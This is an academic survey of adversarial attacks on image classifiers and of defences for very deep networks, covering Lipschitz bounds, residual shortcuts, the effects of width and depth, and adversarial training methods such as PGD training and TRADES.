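# Defending very deep neural networks against adversarial attacks: methods and their limits

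## Adversarial attacks and very deep networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network has learned from labelled examples to sort photographs into classes such as "cat" or "truck", and it classifies the original photograph correctly. An attacker then alters the pixels by amounts that a person can hardly see, and the network assigns the altered picture to another class, often with high confidence. Speech recognisers and malware detectors have the same weakness.

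Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to spam filters, which spammers evaded by adding characters to their emails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to the problem in neural networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to cause a mistake. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, which an accident of one training run would not explain.

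### Definitions, budgets and datasets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier scores each class, chooses the class with the highest score, and correctly assigns an input x to class c. Another input z is an adversarial example at x if the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than c, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and z is a legal input. For an image, this last condition means that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. It is one part of the threat model, which is the full statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change.

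A budget means nothing until one says how to measure distance, and the usual measures are norms of the difference v = z − x:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |vᵢ|. The attacker may touch every pixel, but each only a little.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, √(Σvᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|vᵢ|.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed, by however much.

None of these measures matches human vision exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and roughly track what people notice.

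Most of the measurements come from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, from which networks commonly take crops of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is much easier, and attackers are often allowed an ℓ∞ budget as large as 0.3 on it.

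*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 defended models, gives the standard budgets as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels. The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit different perturbations. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. However, the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to move one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Some older ImageNet work used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and a more restricted attacker, so its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those at 4/255.

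### Why tiny changes add up

Changes of eight levels in 255 look too small to matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with simple arithmetic why they can. Suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative one. With ε = 8/255, a single such change moves the score by about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, and together they move it by

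3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

For n inputs and an average weight size m, the shift is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. If the correct class led by less than 0.96, this perturbation would erase the lead.

Random noise of the same size does far less, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. If the sign of each change were random and every weight had size m = 0.01, the typical shift would be ε·m·√n, or about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training with such noise is also a very inefficient way to prevent adversarial examples. As a control, they trained a network on MNIST digits with random noise added. It still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples in two versions of the experiment, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

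Researchers dispute how far this explains the failures of deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the sum above to apply to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that real images and their adversarial counterparts lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them is markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. This result weakens the linear explanation for real networks, but the arithmetic still holds for linear classifiers, which attackers also fool easily. The failures of deep networks therefore probably come partly from the number of inputs and partly from the behaviour of stacked layers.

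### How attackers find adversarial examples

Training a network means adjusting its weights, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, x, to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value were raised slightly.

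The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the direction and takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is exactly the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget for a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation of it for a deep network. Even so, it raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87% on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1.

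A single long step can overshoot where the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, in the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. In ℓ∞, projection clips any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from several. PGD-n denotes PGD with n steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and for any one image the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no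 attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work found defended networks on which standard PGD performs badly, so testing a defence with PGD alone is not enough.

Two other attacks are common in the literature. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer. It minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty that is lower when the wrong class outscores the others. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks without tuning them for each model, and Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

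Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must make it predict a particular one, such as a chosen person's identity in a face-recognition system. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, this choice can greatly affect the robustness score, because a network that resists being pushed into a randomly chosen class may still be easily pushed into a neighbouring one.

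Clean accuracy is the percentage of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit, because it counts only the test images for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget.

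### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and its defence, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds adversarial examples on a substitute model. The second method, called a transfer attack, works because an adversarial example built on one model often fools another, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed. Black-box attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. When black-box attacks are stronger, the white-box test is usually flawed, often because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples.

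All of these attacks happen after training has finished, and security researchers call them evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. The survey by Yuan and colleagues covers only evasion and assumes the attacker can modify neither the trained model nor its training set.

Some papers blur the distinction between data poisoning and evasion. Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues (2020) present their method in *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* as a defence against "data poisoning", but their experiments use FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on test images. Perturbed images enter training only when the defender adds them, with correct labels, to make the network more robust. The results therefore apply to evasion and give no evidence about an attacker who corrupts a training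 set.

### Layers, shortcuts and model names

A neural network is a chain of functions, f(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾(… f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))), in which each f⁽ⁱ⁾ is a layer. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces one channel of output. The last layer produces the class scores, or logits. Depth is the number of layers with weights, and width is the number of channels in each layer.

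Most image networks use batch normalisation between convolutions to rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread. During training, it computes the mean and spread from the current batch of images, but at test time it uses averages stored from training. These averages describe the training images, which matters when those images are a mixture of clean and adversarial ones.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. Its error was also higher on the training images, which rules out overfitting. Training had missed a better solution, since a 34-layer network could match the trained 18-layer one by copying its layers and adding sixteen that pass their input through unchanged. He and colleagues thought the cause was unlikely to be vanishing gradients,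 where the training signal shrinks towards zero on its way back through the layers, because they had used batch normalisation and checked that the gradients kept a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but training for three times as long did not fix the problem, and they left the cause open.

Their remedy was the residual block. A group of two or three layers computes a correction F(x), and a shortcut carries the block's input around those layers and adds it back, so that the output is

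y = F(x) + x.

If a block should ideally pass its input through unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than teaching several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. The shortcuts add no weights. With them, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, well below that of the 18-layer version. He and colleagues also trained networks with 152 layers on ImageNet and 1,202 on CIFAR-10. The 1,202-layer network fitted its training images almost perfectly, but its test error was 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for a 110-layer network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset.

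ResNet-d is a residual network with d layers. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced wide residual networks, written WRN-d-k, which have d layers and k times the basic number of channels. The CIFAR-10 versions have an initial convolution followed by three groups of blocks with 16k, 32k and 64k channels. With two convolutions per block and N blocks per group, the depth is 6N + 4, a formula that *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) also gives. WRN-28-10 thus has four blocks per group, and WRN-94-16 has fifteen, with up to 1,024 channels.

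Depth alone is a poor measure of a network's size, because the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of blocks but with the square of the width. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that a 40-layer network four times the basic width had slightly fewer weights than a thin 1,001-layer network, trained in an eighth of the time, and was more accurate on clean images. When a deeper network is more robust than a shallower one, the cause may therefore be either the extra layers or the extra weights.

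The phrase "very deep" has no fixed meaning. Around 2015 it referred to networks of 16 to 30 layers. Hassanin and colleagues apply it to ResNet-50. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 94 layers, and *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) trains a ResNet-638 on ImageNet. These networks differ more than tenfold in depth, and a difficulty that appears at 50 layers under one training recipe may be absent at 638 layers under another.

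### The main families of defence

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Other researchers change the network itself, either by adjusting its depth, width and normalisation or by adding layers and loss terms meant to suppress perturbations as they pass through. Hassanin and colleagues, for example, add blocks that process the output of each convolutional stage and a loss that separates the classes. Input cleaning leaves the classifier unchanged and filters, compresses or reconstructs each image first, while detectors try to recognise and reject adversarial inputs. Other methods provide mathematical guarantees, either by limiting how much the output can change or by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking a vote. When Croce and Hein surveyed the field in 2020, stronger attacks had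 broken most earlier defences. Adversarial training was among the few that remained effective, and the methods with guarantees could not yet match its measured robustness on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

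## What many layers do to a small perturbation

When an attacker changes an image, the perturbation passes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can lengthen it, shorten it or change its direction. The changes in length multiply across layers, so a modest stretch in each could turn an invisible change in the pixels into a large change in the class scores. Whether this happens depends on the network's weights, shortcut connections and training.

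### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose that one layer, f₁, has the constant K₁ and the next, f₂, has K₂. Applying the definition twice gives

‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x′))‖ ≤ K₂‖f₁(x) − f₁(x′)‖ ≤ K₂K₁‖x − x′‖.

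Repeating the step for every layer shows that the constant of the whole network is at most the product K₁K₂…K_L. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two values further apart, so it doesn't increase the product. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) therefore gives the product of the spectral norms as an upper bound on the constant of a network of linear or convolutional layers with such functions between them.

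Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what this product looks like for random weights. They assumed that the weights in layer j are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σⱼ, and that the layer has hⱼ outputs. The expected Lipschitz constant is then at most

∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) σⱼ.

Now let every layer have width h, and let σ = √(2/h). This is He initialisation, a common choice of starting weights for ReLU networks. Each factor becomes 2√h × √(2/h) = 2√2, or about 2.83. The bound is about 10⁸ for 18 layers and 4 × 10²² for 50.

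Huang and colleagues thought their formula suggests that wider and deeper networks are less robust. The claim about width depends on holding σ fixed, because the width cancels out under He initialisation. The claim about depth remains, but it is based on an upper bound for random weights, and the true value can be small even when the bound is large.

### Worst-case and typical growth

A perturbation can reach the product bound only if it comes out of each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, which almost never happens with independent random weights. A layer with He initialisation has a maximum stretch of about 2.83, but on average it leaves the squared length of a vector unchanged, because the weights double it and the ReLU halves it.

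Some networks reach the bound. If every layer doubles its input and all the values are positive, 50 layers multiply any difference by 2⁵⁰. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) states that no substantially tighter bound can be derived for the whole family of networks without further assumptions. The same family also contains networks whose constants shrink exponentially with depth, until the output hardly depends on the input.

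For random networks, mathematicians have now closed most of the gap. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proved a lower bound that does not depend on depth, but its upper bound still grew exponentially with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, found the true rate for fully connected networks with He-type weights and no added constants (biases). With d inputs and L hidden layers, the ℓ2 constant is, up to a fixed factor,

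√(d · ln(eL)).

Going from 18 to 50 layers raises this expression by about 12%, but the product bound by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the constant is √d times larger, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, and it grows just as slowly with depth. In these networks, the number of inputs therefore matters far more than the number of layers.

The proof requires a layer width of at least the order of dL⁶ ln(eL), which is hundreds of billions of units for CIFAR-10 and 18 layers. When Dirksen and colleagues allowed biases, their upper bound grew with √L, which is faster than without biases but still far from exponential. The theorem shows that depth alone need not amplify perturbations, but it does not cover networks of practical width or trained weights.

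Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of trained networks. The lower bound is the largest norm, across many images, of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

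The true constant is probably much closer to the lower bound. To look for inputs where the network is steeper, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms in a ResNet-18 and blended them at random. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with only two inputs, they sampled the whole input space densely and estimated the constant at 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and a product of 389. They did not search for the worst possible image in either test, so the true constant of a large network could still be well above the measured value.

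*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) supports this view for networks small enough that the constant can be computed exactly. As the networks became wider, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the error of the quick estimates kept growing.

Training also changes the constant considerably. In a small fully connected network, Khromov and Singh saw its lower bound grow 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. Results about random weights describe networks before training. Here, training had a much larger effect than the 12% change that the random-network formula predicts for going from 18 to 50 layers.

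Robustness depends on how far the correct class's score leads the others, relative to the network's sensitivity. Neither the product bound nor the exact Lipschitz constant measures that lead, so neither is enough to determine which of two networks is more robust. For example, multiplying all the weights in the last layer by ten raises both the Lipschitz constant and every gap between class scores tenfold, so the predictions and the adversarial examples stay the same.

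### What shortcuts change

A residual block outputs x + F(x). If the branch F has Lipschitz constant K, the block's constant is at most 1 + K, because the shortcut passes the perturbation on unchanged and the branch adds at most K times the perturbation's length. With K = 0.1, fifty blocks have a bound of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so its bound would be about 4.6.

The improvement comes from the branch's small bound. Two layers with He initialisation have a product bound of 8, so a residual block with these layers as its branch has a bound of 9. Fifty of these blocks have a bound of about 10⁴⁷·⁷, compared with 10⁴⁵·² for the same hundred layers without shortcuts. Ordinary training does nothing specific to keep the branch's bound K at 0.1.

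In real residual networks, sensitivity rises and falls with depth. Huang and colleagues attacked adversarially trained 34-layer wide residual networks with PGD-20 and measured how much each block's output changed per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation. This ratio increased from block to block within each of the network's three stages and dropped between stages. Part of the drop may occur because the measure adds up the changes in all output values, and each new stage has half as many values as the one before.

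They also found that making the first stage narrower reduced the sensitivity of that stage but not of the whole network. Their product bound would have predicted a reduction in both. They attributed the difference to interactions between distant layers, which the bound ignores. In a separate grid search, adding blocks to the first two stages improved robustness, while adding them to the last stage reduced it.

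### Width, depth and starting weights

Two theoretical analyses are attempts to replace the worst-case product with something closer to typical behaviour. Both cover fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay near their random starting values, a regime called lazy training.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, asked how much the output changes on average when the perturbation is random. Their measure is the expected size of

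∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂),

where x̂ is a random point within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, and the average runs over images, perturbations and starting weights. They call it "perturbation stability", although a larger value means a less stable network. For width m, depth L, d inputs and o outputs, their upper bound under He initialisation, divided by ε, is of the order of

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

For a fixed depth, the first term rises with width, peaks and then falls towards zero, so adding width hurts at first and helps later. The bound worsens with depth, but polynomially rather than exponentially. The first term becomes small only when the width is well above L³, where L is the number of layers. L³ is 5,832 for 18 layers and 125,000 for 50.

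The choice of initial weights can reverse the effect of depth. LeCun initialisation uses a standard deviation of √(1/m) instead of √(2/m), which multiplies the bound by about 0.71 for each additional layer, so deeper networks look exponentially more robust. But the signal from the image shrinks along with the perturbation, which makes deep networks hard to train, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Smaller outputs also reduce the correct class's lead over the others, so lower sensitivity does not necessarily make the predictions safer.

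The experiments matched these trends, with average sensitivity rising with depth under He initialisation and falling under LeCun initialisation. However, the networks had only 2 to 10 layers, and the measure used random perturbations, which do far less damage than adversarial ones of the same size.

The second analysis concerns width and uses a deliberate attacker. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Wu, Chen and colleagues split robust accuracy into two parts. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct, so here a higher value is better.

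They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. A parameter λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ = 6, making the network ten times wider had these effects under PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Width factor | Clean accuracy | Stable predictions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
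| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |

The wider networks were more robust than the thinnest one because they classified more clean images correctly, even though their predictions were slightly less stable. From width 5 to width 10, the gain in clean accuracy no longer made up for the loss of stability.

To explain this decline, Wu and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of the order of √(mH) for a network of width m and depth H. This is again an upper bound, so it is consistent with wider networks being more sensitive but does not prove that they are. It also holds only when the ℓ2 perturbation budget is smaller than a constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. For 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the bound does not cover the budgets used in the experiments. More persuasively, they measured input gradients near the training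 images during training and found that wider networks generally had larger ones.

Zhu and colleagues found that enough width reduces sensitivity, while Wu and colleagues found that width increases it. The results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues studied random perturbations of networks near their starting weights, while Wu and colleagues studied attacks on fully trained networks, so the latter's measurements are more relevant to a defender.

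### Why deep networks need shortcuts for adversarial training

A third analysis follows the weights during the first steps of adversarial training. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (2023), used mean-field theory, which replaces the many random weights of a very wide layer with their average statistical effect. They bounded the change that an attacker can cause in the output by

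ε · β · ω^(L/2),

where β depends on the norms and on the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a ReLU network without shortcuts, ω is half the weight variance, after scaling by width. He initialisation makes ω exactly 1, so at the start the bound does not grow with depth at all.

Adversarial training tries to reduce this change, partly by shrinking the weights. In a plain network, ω then falls below 1. The squared length of the training gradient is multiplied by ω^L as it passes back through L layers, so even a modest fall in ω greatly shrinks the gradient in a deep network. If ω dropped to 0.9, 15% of the squared length would remain at the first layer of an 18-layer network, but only 0.5% would remain in a 50-layer network, and training would stall.

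With shortcuts, ω is 1 plus half the scaled weight variance, so it cannot fall below 1 however small the weights become, and the gradient cannot vanish in this way. Shortcuts raise the bound on what the attacker can do, but only slightly if the branches are weak. If each branch typically adds 0.1 times the length of its input, ω is 1.01, and fifty layers multiply the perturbation by about 1.28. The worst-case calculation for a branch constant of 0.1 gave a factor of 117 because it assumed that every contribution points the same way.

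The theory also predicts that adversarial training uses up a network's capacity. Kumano and colleagues measured capacity with the Fisher-Rao norm, which reflects how strongly the outputs respond when all the weights change by the same small proportion. After t training steps, a network of depth L and width N has a capacity of the order of

L − tL²/N.

Doubling the depth doubles the initial capacity but quadruples the rate of loss, while doubling the width halves that rate. A designer going from 18 to 50 layers would have to make the network almost eight times wider to keep the rate constant.

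In an MNIST experiment with ε = 0.3, plain 20-layer networks failed to fit the training images under adversarial training at a width of 256 but succeeded at 512. Ordinary training reached high accuracy at every depth and width tested, so the difficulty came from training adversarially. This is a reason to prefer residual networks for adversarial training, separate from how they respond to a perturbation once trained.

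The formulas assume infinitely wide layers and far fewer training steps than the width. Kumano and colleagues found that the formulas usually fit well when the width exceeds about 1,000, but that some become less accurate as training continues. The expression for capacity is therefore a guide to how depth and width interact early in training, but it cannot give the best depth for a fully trained network.

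### Measurements on undefended networks

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) is the best-known comparison of networks not trained to resist attacks, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families. They took 1,000 test images, excluded those that a model already misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the model assign each remaining image to a randomly chosen class.

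A model's architecture family affected its robustness more than its size did. AlexNet, with 8 layers and 60 million weights, was the most robust model and one of the least accurate. Along the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a model fell linearly with the logarithm of its classification error, by about 5 levels out of 255 each time the error halved. The fitted formula gives about 10 levels for AlexNet and 3 for NASNet, the most accurate model.

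Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, however, deeper versions were slightly more robust in ℓ∞, the opposite of what the product bound would suggest. This is weak evidence that depth itself helps, because the deeper versions also had more weights (26, 45 and 61 million for the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers).

Su and colleagues also tested transfer attacks between all 306 ordered pairs of models. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families, untargeted examples built on one model fooled models of other depths almost every time. Most examples transferred much less well between families, although those built on VGG models fooled many other kinds of network. The near-perfect rates come from attacks with a budget of 0.3, or about 76 levels out of 255, which is far above the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Transfer at that size is weak evidence that two networks are vulnerable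 to the same small perturbations.

The later *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise found little relation between size and robustness across model families. Within a family, larger models tended to be more robust, but the advantage was sometimes marginal and did not appear in every family. Such rankings can also depend on the perturbation budget. Two earlier studies had disagreed on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traced the conflict to their different budgets. It therefore tested 55 ImageNet models over a range of budgets. A small advantage for deeper networks at one budget may likewise disappear at another.

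### Defences based on the theory

If wider networks lose stability under adversarial training, one remedy is to penalise unstable predictions more heavily. Wu and colleagues found that the best penalty weight, λ, was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. At width 10, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.2% to 56.4% but reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

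Searching for the best λ on a large network takes a lot of compute. Width Adjusted Regularization instead tunes λ on a thin network and records the ratio between the ordinary loss and the penalty. It then adjusts λ continually while the wide network trains to keep that ratio. For WRN-34-10, this took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for a manual search, and gave the same robust accuracy. The network scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, against 53.08% for the published TRADES model of the same architecture. The gain is small but credible, because AutoAttack is a strong standard attack.

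Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, started from the product bound itself. In stochastic depth, training randomly skips some layers and passes their input straight on. A skipped layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so skipping layers with larger constants should reduce the product. Their method skips later layers more often: in a network of L layers, it skips layer l with probability

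p(l) = 1 − κ^(l/L),

where κ is a target they set to 0.7. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Tiny, a small transformer with 12 blocks, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Mean local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 91.0% | 30.4% | 0.0111 |
| Skipping rises linearly to 10% | 89.3% | 26.0% | 0.0153 |
| Lipschitz-guided skipping | 90.9% | 33.1% | 0.0119 |

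The method gained 2.7 percentage points under PGD-20 and about as much under the AutoAttack components. But the mean, median and maximum of the measured Lipschitz constants were all slightly higher with skipping than without it, so these measurements do not support the proposed explanation for the gain.

The derivation has errors too. If a layer with constant ℓ is skipped with probability p, its expected constant is (1 − p)ℓ + p. Nayal and colleagues start with this expression but then swap the two probabilities, and the resulting condition would favour skipping fewer layers. A target of 0.7 is also impossible to reach when the layers have constants above 1, since skipping can only lower each factor to 1. Their formula gives a skipping probability of 30% for the last block, but their worked example gives about 10%.

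The accuracy figures need independent confirmation. Ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks usually keep almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but the unprotected baseline kept 30.4%, so the attacks may have been too weak. The reported drop in computation, from 1.075 to 0.273 billion operations per image, is also hard to explain, because the formula skips only about 17% of the blocks on average.

Nayal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Such a bound is particularly hard to prove for a transformer, because its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Khromov and Singh point out that vision transformers therefore lack the theoretical upper bound that convolutional networks have. A proof would probably require restricting the range of inputs or changing the attention layers, as some designers do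 when they build networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound.

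## Adversarial training of very deep networks

Useful bounds on a deep network's sensitivity are hard to prove, so most defenders instead train the network on the attacks it should resist. This approach, adversarial training, has worked on residual networks with as many as 638 layers. However, it takes many times more computation than standard training and lowers clean accuracy, and the network can lose the robustness it gained if training runs too long.

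### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of perturbations δ within the budget, and E is the average over images x and labels y. The outer minimisation trains the network against the attack, which is the inner maximisation. If the true maximum loss for an image were small enough, no perturbation in S could change its prediction. PGD only approximates this maximum, so the loss during training can be lower than the true worst case.

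One training step on a batch of images works as follows:

1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget of each image and takes several PGD steps.
2. The network classifies the attacked images, and the training program computes the loss using the original, correct labels.
3. The program computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and takes a small step against it: θ ← θ − η∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), where δ* is the perturbation that the attack found and η is the learning rate.

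The weights have now changed, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

The third step treats δ* as a constant, although it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU functions have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

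"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training. Small networks that classified clean images well after ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. A robust network has to keep the whole region within ε of each image on the correct side of the decision boundary, which usually takes a more complicated boundary.

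### The cost of a ten-step attack

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass, which computes the class scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each attack step adds another pair of passes, so an update with a ten-step attack takes eleven pairs instead of one, and training is roughly eleven times slower. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) rounds this to a factor of N for an N-step attack.

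Training with a 30-step attack multiplies the computation needed by about 31 for both shallow and deep networks, but deeper networks need more computation to begin with. ResNet-638 has 4.2 times as many layers as ResNet-152. If the computation per pass grows in proportion, training ResNet-638 with the attack takes about 130 (31 × 4.2) times as much computation as training ResNet-152 without it.

### TRADES and the loss of clean accuracy

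The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They split the robust error into two parts: the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack, and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

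min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′−x‖≤ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, whether or not those predictions are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Zhang and colleagues call the penalty's weight 1/λ, while Wu and colleagues call it λ in the width experiments described earlier.

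A larger β buys robustness with clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

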